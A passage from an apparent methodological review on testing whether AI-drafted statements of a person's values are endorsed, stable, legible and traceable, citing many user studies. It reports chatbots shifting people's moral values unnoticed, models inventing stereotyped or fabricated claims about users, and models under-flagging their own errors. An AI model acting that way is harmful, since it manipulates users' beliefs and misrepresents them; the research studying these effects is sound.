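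Participants also didn't always disagree with the opposite persona. One gave both the chat answer and the opposite answer a 6, explaining that they weren't contradictory. Another rated both highly on a question about good and evil because he agreed with parts of each. Like the people in the Swedish park who defended reversed opinions, these two could see merit in both sides.

### Style and stance

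A participant can decide that an answer is "like me" because it expresses her position, which Yun, Su and Wang call stance, or because it is written the way she talks, which they call style. Their rating deliberately combined the two, since people in the pilot study naturally judged both at once. Yun, Su and Wang acknowledge that an answer could therefore score well by matching someone's tone while misrepresenting their values, or score badly despite getting the values right. Participants sometimes separated the two in their comments, as when one believed what an answer said but would never have put it that way.

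The confound favours the chat persona, which had access to how each person wrote. Style was the most common theme in the comments, and one participant recognised "the exact words" she used. The survey persona had only 19 numbers, so it could match a participant's position but not their writing style. If style explains any of the chat persona's 26-point lead, that lead overstates how well it captured people's values.

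Style can also give away the opposite persona. In an example the researchers print, the personas are asked about community and individual freedom. The other three chat casually, with phrases like "that's a tough one", while the opposite persona begins "Regarding the importance of societal structures" and continues in the same stiff style. A participant could reject that answer without considering what it says about freedom.

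Personal details can also undermine the blinding. One participant noticed that the chat persona mentioned national parks and her fear of heights, which made the answer feel personal to her. The same details revealed that the answer came from her conversations, even without a label. A values card that mentions a scare in college would be just as easy to recognise among four cards. Picking it out would show that the participant remembers the interview, but not that she endorses the value.

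### Choosing between two charts

In the next part of the study, participants compared charts of all 19 values, again without knowing the sources. One chart came from the person's survey answers, and another came from a model that had read the chats and answered the same 57 questions on the person's behalf. Each participant made three choices: the survey chart against its opposite, the model's chart against its opposite, and the survey chart against the model's. To make the opposites, the researchers inverted the scores, so a value two points above a person's average moved to two points below it.

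Yun, Su and Wang give no figures for the two rounds with inverted charts. They say only that participants generally found the opposite persona easy to identify in the earlier test. Even a perfect score in those rounds would have been weak evidence, because an inverted chart is wrong about every strong priority.

When participants compared the survey chart with the model's chart, 15 (75%) chose the survey chart as the better representation of their values and five (25%) chose the model's. With only 20 participants, the true share who prefer the survey chart could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The survey chart also summarised participants' own answers, so some may have preferred it because it matched what they remembered saying.

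Even so, this is a much more demanding test than asking whether a portrait is accurate. When participants saw a map of topics and feelings drawn from their chats, with no alternative beside it, 18 of the 20 agreed that it represented their values accurately. The map and the chart differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but most participants approved of one machine-made portrait and then turned down another once they had a good alternative.

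Some of the five who preferred the model's chart had reasons to distrust their survey answers. One realised she had misread several questions. Another thought Korean respondents like her tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale. One participant who chose the survey chart pointed out that she had shown Day only small parts of herself.

Measures of the model's accuracy on individual answers also need a baseline. On average, 63.6% of its answers fell within one point of the participant's own on the six-point scale, but random guesses would come that close 44% of the time if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale. Questions about thinking independently had an especially high rate, 74.6%, but scored only 0.01 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Presumably nearly everyone considers independent thinking important,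 so the model could come close without any information about the individual. Humility had a lower raw rate, 58.7%, but the highest corrected score, 0.48.

### When an explanation changes the answer

After the blind choices, participants could read the model's reasons for each of its survey answers. One man had given a 5 to the importance of his country being secure and stable. The model gave it a 2 because he had never brought the subject up with Day. When he read this, he said it was really true and that he just didn't think about it. The researchers describe this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgment.

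The model had no evidence that he didn't care about national security. People often leave out things they value, especially when talking to a friend about their day. A fluent explanation made the omission seem to reveal something about him, and he began to doubt an answer he had given on his own.

Other participants responded differently. One woman rated caring for nature 5, but the model gave it a 2. She thought the lower score was fair in one respect, because she cares about nature but does little to protect it. She had reinterpreted the question and still held the value. A man rated the same value 6, and the model again gave it a 2. He objected that the model should have inferred that he cares about nature from his interest in meditation. Both drew on their own lives, which makes their responses better evidence of reflection than simply agreeing with the model's reason would be.

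Researchers should record the participant's choice before showing her any explanation. If they ask again afterwards, they should report both answers, because the two measure different things.

### Earlier work on statements for groups

Systems that draft statements for whole groups have relied on choices among alternatives. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish and colleagues turned the free-text opinions of 100 people into five statements meant to represent the group proportionally. A language model wrote new statements and estimated how much each person would like them. A 2025 successor with the same main title uses GPT-4o for both jobs and considers many candidate statements at each step to reduce the effect of the model's errors.

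Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the Habermas Machine to write statements of common ground. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the system samples 16 statements, predicts how each group member would rank them and keeps the winner. It repeats this until it has four winners, which the members themselves rank. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts revised versions for another vote.

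*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, they chose the machine's statement in 56% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. They found it clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but no better or worse at including the minority's. Participants may therefore have preferred the machine's statements partly because they were well written, and the same could happen with a values card.

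Looking back on the project in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. The system did well largely because it picked statements it predicted people would like. Those statements may have fit the group's opinions or may have had appealing wording, and the rankings alone can't separate the two. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also found that the system gave minority views too much weight after processing the group's criticisms. Tests of other systems in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found the reverse problem, with every model's summaries representing minority opinions less well than other opinions.

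*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the Habermas Machine's result "underdetermined" because participants may have integrated their perspectives or merely found the statements acceptable. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds a similar theme in several critiques, that people should also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. In a newer system, *Habermolt* (2026), an AI agent interviews each user, then writes an opinion and ranks statements on their behalf. Users can edit the agent's output, but unless they do, its ranking only predicts their choice and isn't evidence that they endorse anything.

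A team that compares values cards should select every card in the same way. If it drafts 16 cards for a participant, shows her the one a model predicts she will like most, and compares it with an unselected decoy, her card has an unfair advantage. The decoy should also be the card the model predicts she will like most, out of 16 written for somebody else.

### Making the choice fair

To keep participants from choosing a statement because it is better written, researchers could have one model rewrite every statement to the same length, tone and level of detail, and remove anything that identifies the participant. Strangers could then rate how admirable each statement sounds, and the final comparison could use statements with similar ratings. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design for personality tests, with alternatives matched for desirability.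 The design is useful as an example, but it was tested on language models playing 50 invented people, so the results are not evidence about how human participants would respond.

A model that rewrites the cards to smooth out their style may also remove the commitment that distinguishes a card from its near miss. Someone should check the rewritten pairs against the interview before participants see them.

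A forced choice can also hide that none of the statements fits. One participant in the chart study felt conflicted because she valued loyalty and reliability, which appeared in one chart but not the other. The study counted her choice as a simple preference. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) used a better procedure to compare data charts. Its ten volunteers rated each chart separately, then chose one or said that they liked both equally. The separate ratings can show whether a participant likes both options or neither.

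When testing value statements, researchers should add a "none of these" option and ask anyone who picks it what is missing. They could also leave the participant's own statement out of some sets of statements. If this doesn't make participants choose "none of these" more often, they are probably settling for whatever sounds best, and researchers should trust their other choices less.

The order of the statements can also sway the choice, as position did in the stockings experiment. Randomising the order keeps this effect from favouring one kind of statement across a study, but it doesn't correct any individual's choice. To do that, researchers would have to show the same set again in a different order.

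Showing participants a decoy could lead some of them to adopt it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), an AI system recommended an answer and sometimes contrasted it with an alternative. When people rejected the recommendation, they were more likely to pick the alternative if the system had shown it to them. They picked randomly chosen alternatives about as often as carefully predicted ones. Researchers can check for this effect in a values study by asking some participants to describe their values afterwards without having seen any decoys, and comparing their descriptions with everyone else's.

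Finally, people may choose without much thought. In Wu's study of swapped replies, participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose, or running a tournament of paired choices and checking those choices for consistency.

A consistency check could have participants compare three statements in pairs. A participant who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Someone who chooses at random will contradict herself in a quarter of such sets, so one set is weak evidence of how she chose, but she has only a 24% chance of completing five sets without a contradiction. The check can't catch a participant who always picks the most eloquent statement, because her choices will be consistent.

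## Asking again after a delay

A participant who chose a card because it was eloquent may like it less two weeks later, so delayed re-endorsement involves asking her about it again.

### What a delay removes and what it leaves

Participants who are asked again on a plain form a fortnight later should no longer endorse the values out of courtesy to the chatbot. This is mostly because the chatbot is no longer asking, so a researcher could get much of the benefit on the same day by having someone else ask.

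A delay should also remove the extra weight people give to whatever they have just been thinking about. Someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing her career with a chatbot may see ambition as more important than she usually does.

Someone who endorses the text again after a delay may do so because she is still persuaded by the chatbot, because she remembers her first answer and repeats it, or because she feels she ought to be consistent. People who say yes to everything will do so again, and a text that fits nearly everybody will fit just as well a month later.

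### A shift that faded within minutes

Some effects of talking to a chatbot disappear very quickly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 US adults give advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone must choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live. After each dilemma, participants answered 19 survey questions about their values.

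Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to about ten minutes, while a fourth group read a fixed AI-written text about it. The models had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything, and these did not name any values.

The survey measured how much weight people gave to personal interests, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as security and concern for others. After the conversation, the three chatbot groups had moved towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the reading group, on a six-point scale. That is 0.37 to 0.51 of the standard deviation between people (d). One dilemma later, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

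The delay was very short, as the whole session took a median of 28.8 minutes and the last round only about six. The experiment therefore did not measure what happens after days or weeks. The chatbot groups' scores also did not return fully to their starting level. Between the second and third surveys they fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the reading group's rose by 0.11, so roughly a third of the narrowing came from the reading group's rise. The p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points on each final difference, so a modest effect may have remained.

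Even so, a card drafted at the end of a conversation could record a priority that the participant would have reported less strongly ten minutes later. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, independently of it, or after a delay. Asking participants what they thought of the model would not have been enough, because those ratings did not reliably predict how much their reported values had changed.

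### Shifts that lasted two weeks

The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* was instructed to persuade, and its effects lasted much longer. Participants recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated eight acts before and after five-minute conversations. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot argued for a stricter or more lenient view of four acts. For the other four, it talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the 53 participants rated the same acts again.

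| What the chatbot did | People | Before (1–9) | Right after (1–9) | Two weeks later (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The paper describes the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the ratings right after the conversation and at the follow-up did not differ significantly. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing, so, as in the study of dilemmas, their opinion of the chatbot did not reveal that it had influenced them.

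Some of the lasting change is probably due to regression to the mean rather than persuasion. This is the tendency of high and low answers to drift towards the middle when people answer again. The chatbot also argued towards the middle of the scale, which was 5, so both effects moved answers in the same direction.

The researchers tested for this using the acts that the chatbot had not discussed. Where participants had first rated these acts above 5, the ratings did not change during the session but fell significantly by the follow-up. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed low, which the researchers take as evidence of lasting persuasion. But if ratings of the undiscussed acts fell while ratings of the discussed acts stayed the same, the gap between them narrowed. The immediate effect looks real, but some of the change at two weeks would have happened without the chatbot.

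In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing two persuasive models with each other. They programmed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. Participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models, chosen at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

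In a sample of 124, people who had talked to the rule-based model leaned more towards rules than the other group did right after the discussions, with an effect size of 0.90. Two weeks later, the effect size was 0.53. The corresponding difference in how much people leaned towards consequences fell from 0.98 to 0.73, so more than half of each effect remained.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments instead of complying superficially. Politeness is an unlikely explanation, because no model was present at the follow-up. But participants were judging the same 20 dilemmas for the third time, and some may have remembered the verdicts they reached with the model and repeated them. The researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit this, but did not test what participants remembered. Other participants may have internalised an argument and kept its conclusion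 because nobody had since put the opposing case to them, and they might drop it if they heard that case.

### Keeping an answer one never gave

People can also hold on to opinions they were tricked into. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had people in Sweden rate political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. When participants went over their answers with an experimenter, they accepted about half of the false ones, much like the people in the Swedish park. They rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

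The table shows how often these later ratings fell on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original answer. The first experiment had 140 participants and the second had 232.

| What happened to the original answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
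| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The trick still had an effect after a week, but the top row exaggerates it. Participants were more likely to accept a false answer when they had been unsure of the real one, and people who are unsure change their answers more anyway. Counting all the altered answers, whether or not anyone corrected them, is fairer because the software chose at random which ones to alter. In the first experiment, 26% of the altered answers were on the opposite side after a week, compared with 12% of the unaltered answers. In the second experiment, the figures were 27% and 17%.

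A random half of the participants had to explain their answers, while the others only confirmed them. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who explained it moved about 10 points further on the 100-point scale. Strandberg and colleagues found no sign that this extra shift faded faster than the rest. How long participants spoke made no detectable difference.

"Why does this matter to you?" is a natural question to ask about a card. But if the card contains an error the participant has missed, explaining why it matters may entrench the error in her mind and make her more likely to accept the card again. A study that asks for reasons in the first session may therefore produce some of the stability it finds in the second. Asking only a random half of the participants for reasons would show how much of the stability comes from the question.

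### Why fading says more than persistence

If a participant accepts a card and rejects it two weeks later, though nothing relevant has happened to her in between, either the card didn't describe her well or she didn't hold the value very firmly. In both cases, the reversal counts against endorsement.

If she accepts the card again, she may well hold the value, but she could also be accepting it because of persuasion, false belief or habit. The second acceptance rules out only explanations that depend on the moment she first accepted it. The people in Sweden kept some false answers generated on a tablet, and the people in Hong Kong kept some verdicts that a chatbot had persuaded them to adopt.

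The studies differ in too many other ways to show that ordinary conversations have brief effects and persuasive ones have lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities over a few minutes, with new questions each time. The Hong Kong researchers measured verdicts on particular acts over two weeks, with the same questions each time. Memory could have helped people repeat their answers only in the second study. To test whether the kind of conversation explains the difference, an experiment would have to use the same follow-up for both kinds.

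### How often people repeat their answers anyway

If 80% of participants accept their cards again, a researcher needs to know whether 80% is high. The natural baseline is test–retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer twice when nobody has tried to change it.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers needed the repeat answers as a baseline for judging how well a language model could predict people's answers. On 150 core questions, people gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have matched their answers 59.3% of the time.

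The same people's personality scores were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two sessions. Each score averages several questions, so slips on single questions tend to cancel out. Researchers could make re-endorsement steadier the same way, by asking about each line of a card instead of asking for a single yes or no.

When people's answers differ after two weeks, most of them probably haven't changed their minds. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports that about 25% of people answer differently when asked the same question twice, even if nothing has changed and they don't remember being asked before. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the figure is roughly 23% when the question is repeated within the same survey, and neither better wording nor stricter screening of respondents reduces it much. So people contradict themselves about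 as often within one survey as over two weeks, although the comparison is rough because the questions differed.

Researchers have long disagreed about why people's answers change when they are asked again. *Measuring Issue Preferences* describes the two main explanations: many people have no real attitude on the question, or the questions measure real attitudes badly. Jenke and King reject both. Whatever the cause, if 20% of participants in a values study withdraw their acceptance, that alone is no reason to think that 20% had accepted only out of politeness.

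The best baseline is how often the same participants repeat their answers to ordinary questions. Researchers can include some of these questions in both sessions, with the same answer options as the question about the card.

A question that nearly everyone answers with "yes" needs extra care. Suppose participants pay no attention and each has a 90% chance of saying yes on each occasion. The chance that someone gives the same answer twice is

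*(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82*

These participants give the same answer on both occasions 82% of the time, slightly more often than the people in Park and colleagues' study, even though they hold no view. Including strangers' cards as decoys would reveal this. If participants also accept the decoys 90% of the time on both occasions, their steady acceptance of their own cards is very weak evidence that they endorse the values on them.

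### Participants who do not come back

Some participants don't answer the second time. In the study of New Year's goals, 70.6% returned after two weeks. The return rate was 72% for Park and colleagues, by their recruitment firm's count, and 89% in the Hong Kong study. Lyu and colleagues lost 34 of their 160 recruits and left them out of the analysis.

Suppose a values study also gets 70.6% of its participants back, and 80% of those who return accept their cards again. The share of all the original participants who would have done so depends on the missing people. If every one of them would have rejected the card, the share is

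*0.706 × 0.80 = 56.5%*

If every one of them would have accepted it, the share is

*56.5% + 29.4% = 85.9%*

The true share lies between these bounds. The distance between them equals the share of people who are missing, so recruiting more participants does not narrow it. Narrowing it requires a higher return rate or a further assumption. For example, if the researchers assume that between 50% and 80% of the missing people would have accepted their cards, the range shrinks to between 71.2% and 80%.

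Even the wide range shows that most participants would have accepted their cards again, whatever the missing people thought. But the study could not claim that the cards were as stable as ordinary survey answers, because 79.5% is well inside the range.

The people who didn't return may differ from those who did in either direction. Someone who agreed just to finish quickly has little reason to return, so the 80% may be too high. But a very obliging person may return because she feels she should, and accept the card again for the same reason.

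Researchers often check whether the people who left resemble those who stayed. In the Hong Kong study, the six who left had given an average initial rating of 6.02, compared with 6.06 for everyone else. Six people are too few for this comparison to be reassuring, and similar starting opinions do not show that those who left would have kept the change. Comparing the two groups' behavior in the first session would be more useful, including how many lines of the card they edited and whether they accepted decoys.

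Losing fewer people between sessions is better still. Park and colleagues paid $30 for the second session, and the Hong Kong researchers telephoned people who had not replied. Phone calls may bring back some of the courtesy that the delay should have removed, so the caller should know nothing about the card.

### What to ask the second time

| Method | What the participant does | What it can show | How it can mislead |
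|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the text again | Reads her card and accepts or rejects it | Whether she still accepts this wording | She may recognise the card and repeat her first answer |
| Free recall | Writes what matters to her in such choices before seeing the card | Whether the value comes to mind without the text | She may be remembering the card |
| Fresh elicitation | Does a new interview or judges new cases | Whether the value appears again from a different starting point | The same model may lead her to the same card |

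Showing people the text again takes the least effort and is the easiest test to pass. Strandberg and colleagues made the repetition less obvious by mixing six old statements with six new ones and telling participants that some might reappear. A values study could similarly mix the old card with several others and ask about each.

A second reading will not reveal problems that the first reading missed. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card could accept its text again with a simple yes, which would not show her reservation.

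For free recall, "What do you pay attention to when you make a choice like this?" is a better question than "What did your card say?", which tests memory of the text. A person can live by a value for years after forgetting a text about it.

The card may still influence her answer. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people tried to remember how they had answered an earlier questionnaire. When they had failed to notice a swapped answer, 68% of the answers they remembered had moved towards the false one. When an answer had not been altered, only 19% of the remembered answers differed from the originals. So if the woman wrote about loyalty and blessing two weeks later, it might only mean that she remembered the model's phrase. Her answer would be more convincing if she mentioned something she had said in the interview that the card had left out, such as considering how others would feel.

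Fresh elicitation is the hardest test. Rahman and colleagues used a version of it, giving participants new questions about the same values each time. They first tested the three sets of questions on 100 other people and found that the sets gave similar results, with an average correlation of 0.79 between them. Without this check, a researcher cannot tell whether someone's answers differ because the person changed or because the questions did.

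If the same model conducts both interviews, two matching cards may reflect the model's habits more than the participant's values. In the same study, each model gave similar replies to different people about the same dilemma, averaging 0.88 to 0.90 on a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is the maximum. The participants' own messages averaged only 0.49 to 0.56.

The second interviewer should therefore be a person or a different model. Different models may still share habits, since all three of these models moved people in the same direction. Plain written questions would avoid the problem. Someone who doesn't know which cards belong together could then judge how well each person's two descriptions match, and compare them with pairs from different people. If the pairs from different people look almost as similar, the match is weak evidence about the individual.

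Researchers can combine the methods if they ask the participant to describe what matters to her before she sees any cards. She can then choose between her old card and some alternatives, and only after that learn which one came from her interview. Showing her the old card first would give her wording to repeat in her later answers.

### How long to wait

The right interval depends on which influence the researcher wants to remove. A few minutes may be enough for much of the salience to fade, as happened with the shift towards personal interests and with one of the preference shifts that Simon and colleagues measured. The effects of social pressure can last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites an experiment in which people stopped conforming to other people's opinions within three days.

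No practical delay will reliably remove the effects of persuasion. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, people read arguments against things they believed. Their belief in non-political statements fell by 1.28 points at first and was still 0.75 points below its original level about 48 days later. Waiting longer would let more of the effect fade, but more people would drop out, and more of those who remained would have real reasons to think differently.

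Two weeks is a reasonable default for a study that can follow up only once. It is much longer than the three days, and Park and colleagues argue that it is short enough that few attitudes will have changed. They compared their results with the General Social Survey's repeat interviews, which are two years apart. On 108 of 131 questions, people were more consistent over two weeks than expected from that survey's reliability figures.

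A larger study could randomly assign people to different intervals, such as three days, two weeks and two months, and follow up with each person only once, so that nobody repeats an answer from an earlier follow-up. Comparing the groups would show how fast acceptance fades, if it does. The researchers would need to report the return rate for each interval, because the two-month group will probably lose the most people.

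### When someone has changed her mind

A participant who rejects her card after two weeks may have learned something. Perhaps she had a child, lost her faith, or tried to live by the value and found that it made her unhappy. Her rejection should not count as a failure, because she may be one of the participants who thought most carefully about the value.

Researchers should record the participant's new answer before mentioning her old one, because she may otherwise defend whichever answer they present as hers. They can then show her both and ask what changed, which answer she stands by now, and whether the first one was right at the time.

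When a participant's answer changes after a delay, her explanation can separate cases that a simple re-endorsement rate would combine. "That was true of me then, but I see it differently now" does not count against the first endorsement. "It never really fitted, but I didn't want to be difficult" describes polite agreement. If she can't explain the difference, she may be one of the many people who answer the same question differently on different days.

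People can invent reasons for a change as easily as for a choice, so a participant who describes a specific event is more convincing than one who says only that she has grown. Researchers should also ask the same questions of some participants who accepted their cards again. Someone who says "I suppose it still sounds right" tells them less than someone who rejects her card and explains what she would write instead.

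## Whether other people can read and use the statement

Asking a participant about her card repeatedly shows only how she responds to it. Outsiders can check things that she can't easily judge herself, such as whether a stranger would understand the card and whether its content came from her.

| Check | What the outsider has | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | The statement and a new case | What does the statement favour here? |
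| Traceability | The statement and the interview transcript | Does each clause rest on something the participant said? |
| Prediction | The statement and a choice she made elsewhere | Does her statement forecast the choice better than someone else's does? |

A statement can pass one of these checks and fail the others. For example, the "Religious Adherence" card is legible when the user is Muslim, but it wrongly predicts what the woman it describes would choose.

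### Whether a reader can apply it

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested replies written by AI advisors, not participants' values. The study needed readers to recognise both what each reply recommended and which value it appealed to. Researchers could adapt its procedure for values cards.

Each reply addressed a dilemma between two values. In one dilemma, someone has to choose between her best friend Maya's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. GPT-5.5 wrote four replies, one for each combination of option and value. One reply recommended the party because Maya needed her friend there, and another recommended it because handling both commitments would build a reputation for discipline.

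The researchers recruited 42 annotators, who gave 408 judgments on 80 replies without knowing the intended answers. The annotators first read each dilemma without advice and said what they would do. They then read replies one at a time and marked the option and the value. They answered a questionnaire about their own values last, so that it would not influence their reading.

A reply passed only if annotators could identify the intended option and the intended value at least 85% of the time. Annotators who shared the value and those who did not also had to identify it at rates within five percentage points of each other. This second requirement is especially useful for values cards, because readers who share a value can fill gaps in the card from their own experience. If only Christians can work out what a card about Scripture implies, other people can't use it to judge a chatbot's answers.

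Annotators recovered the option 98% of the time and the value 94% of the time. The paper also gives 92% for replies that paired a value with the option it naturally favours and 88% for the reverse pairing. Since 94% can't be an average of those two figures, the true rate is a little uncertain. Annotators had only two values to choose between, so guessing would have been right half the time. If 70% of readers understood the reply and the rest guessed, the expected score would be 85%.

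Five readers per reply is also very few. One mistake brings recovery down to 80%, so a reply passed only if all five readers were right. A reply that 90% of people understand would pass only 59% of the time. The comparison between readers who do and don't share the value needs even more data. If the 408 judgments were split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about five points, as large as the gap the researchers wanted to rule out.

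Identifying a value is also easier than applying it. When annotators compared two replies that recommended the same option for different reasons, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5. The same value can also support either option. One reply about Maya used care for her as a reason for her friend to stay at home, because the friend would be too exhausted to be good company. A reader who can tell that a card is about caring for friends may therefore still not know whether it supports going to the party.

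A values study should therefore ask readers for a verdict:

1. Write new cases in which the value on the card conflicts with something else people care about. Show them to some readers without the card, and keep the cases that divide them. Otherwise readers could get the answer from common sense.
2. Ask the participant what her value favours in each case, without showing her the card.
3. Give the card to readers who know nothing about the interview. For each case, they choose one option, the other, or "the card doesn't settle this".
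4. Ask the readers about their own values at the end, and compare those who share the participant's value with those who don't.

The card is vague if the readers disagree with one another. If they agree with one another but not with the participant, the card is clear but misstates what she thinks.

Using language models as readers would cost less than using people. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one model write short profiles of people's values from their past ratings, and trained another to predict further ratings from the profiles. They then gave a third model two profiles and two predictions, and asked it to match them. It matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers had picked the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, which made the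 task easier.

Models may also detect distinctions that people miss. Before recruiting annotators, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate how different the reasons in each pair of replies were, and kept only dilemmas where both pairs scored at least 4 out of 5. Human readers then gave an average rating of 3.02. If people will be using the cards, human readers should test them.

### Whether the participant said it

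Language models often add things about a person that nobody told them. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, invented 150 people and gave 12 models three facts about each, such as a job, a hobby and something that had happened that morning. The models then did six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted each of the resulting 143,616 claims about the people into one of four categories:

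- A grounded claim restates a fact.
- A reasonable claim goes one common-sense step beyond the facts.
- A stereotype fills a gap with what people in that job or group are supposedly like.
- A fabricated claim has no basis in the facts.

Every model produced stereotypes or fabrications in 35% to 49% of its claims. A human annotator checked 400 claims and agreed with Claude on 95% of them about whether the claim went too far, so the categories seem usable. Unsupported claims counted as failures even when they matched the invented person's full profile, which the models had not seen. Traceability needs the same rule, because the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card may well feel loyalty and blessing, but the model had no evidence that she does.

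These percentages probably overstate how much of a values card would be invented, because an interview yields far more than three facts. They also depended heavily on the task. The rate was 27% for gifts, which a model could base on a stated hobby, and 58% for descriptions of the home. It was 48% for letters of recommendation, largely because such letters have to mention particular achievements. A card template may create similar pressure. If it has room for four criteria and the participant has mentioned two, the model has to supply the other two itself.

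To check a card, researchers can split it into clauses and have someone who did not draft it look for support for each clause in the transcript. For interviews, the four categories need a fifth, for clauses that the chatbot suggested and the participant agreed to. On the "Religious Adherence" card, this would cover the criterion about acting in line with one's beliefs, which the woman had only agreed to when asked.

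The checker should also look for omissions, since a card made only of the participant's own phrases can still mislead. Priorities are especially easy to lose, and a reader with a new case often needs them most. In van der Veek's bachelor's thesis, *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (2026), three small language models extracted values from 20 conversations. Their results closely matched those of human coders on which values came up, but matched less consistently on how to rank them.

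van der Veek also designed a card that gives a justification under each value. A direct quotation from the participant would be safer than a justification written by the model. Asking for evidence does seem to help. When Sun and colleagues told models to list their inferences and link each one to a fact, only 0.7% to 4.6% were incorrect.

The drafting model should not be the only checker. Qwen3-8B, which had the most unsupported claims, flagged only 13% of its own claims, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of the lowest rates of unsupported claims, flagged 42%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer problems tended to have more, but this pattern is uncertain with so few models.

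When a clause fails the check, the researchers can still ask the participant whether she wants to adopt it, but they should record a yes as an accepted suggestion.

### Whether it forecasts her choices

A card that describes a value guiding someone's choices should help an outsider predict choices that the drafter never saw. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) made an early attempt at this with GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model questions people about their preferences. The study had 388 participants and covered three topics, one of which was when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.

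Some participants answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, while others wrote a paragraph about their views. Both groups then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated how likely each person was to say yes. On the bread question, its estimates were better after an interview than with no information about the person. But the researchers could not show that interviews worked better than paragraphs, because they had only 20 to 30 people for each method.

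Comparing against no information is a weak test, because GPT-4 would have learned something about how people see bread theft from anybody's interview. GPT-4 also read the whole conversation, so the experiment did not test a short statement.

People's own wording can also fail to predict their choices. In another part of the study, about which email addresses a website should accept, one participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu".

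In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti, 2025), ten people played themselves in a role-playing game about digital privacy, with dilemmas such as whether to help a concierge set up an email account. A version of ChatGPT instructed to work like an anthropologist wrote a moral profile of each player from their diaries, discussions and later reflections. After a gap of a few days, the players were tested with ten yes/no questions about new situations, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer for a discount.

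This version correctly predicted 81% of the answers. A version with the same records and a description of the game, but no anthropological instructions, got 68%, and one with the records alone got 51%. There were only 100 answers from ten people, so these figures are rough. The most instructive failure involved a former law enforcement officer who had seemed very knowledgeable during the game but then said yes to scanning the QR code. The best version predicted only six of the officer's ten answers.

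All three versions had information about the right person, so the comparison doesn't show how well a stranger's profile would have done. Suppose 80% of people would refuse to scan the code, and the other questions divide people in the same way. Someone who always predicted the common answer would be right 80% of the time without reading any profile. The figure to report is

*predictive gain = accuracy with her own statement − accuracy with another participant's statement*

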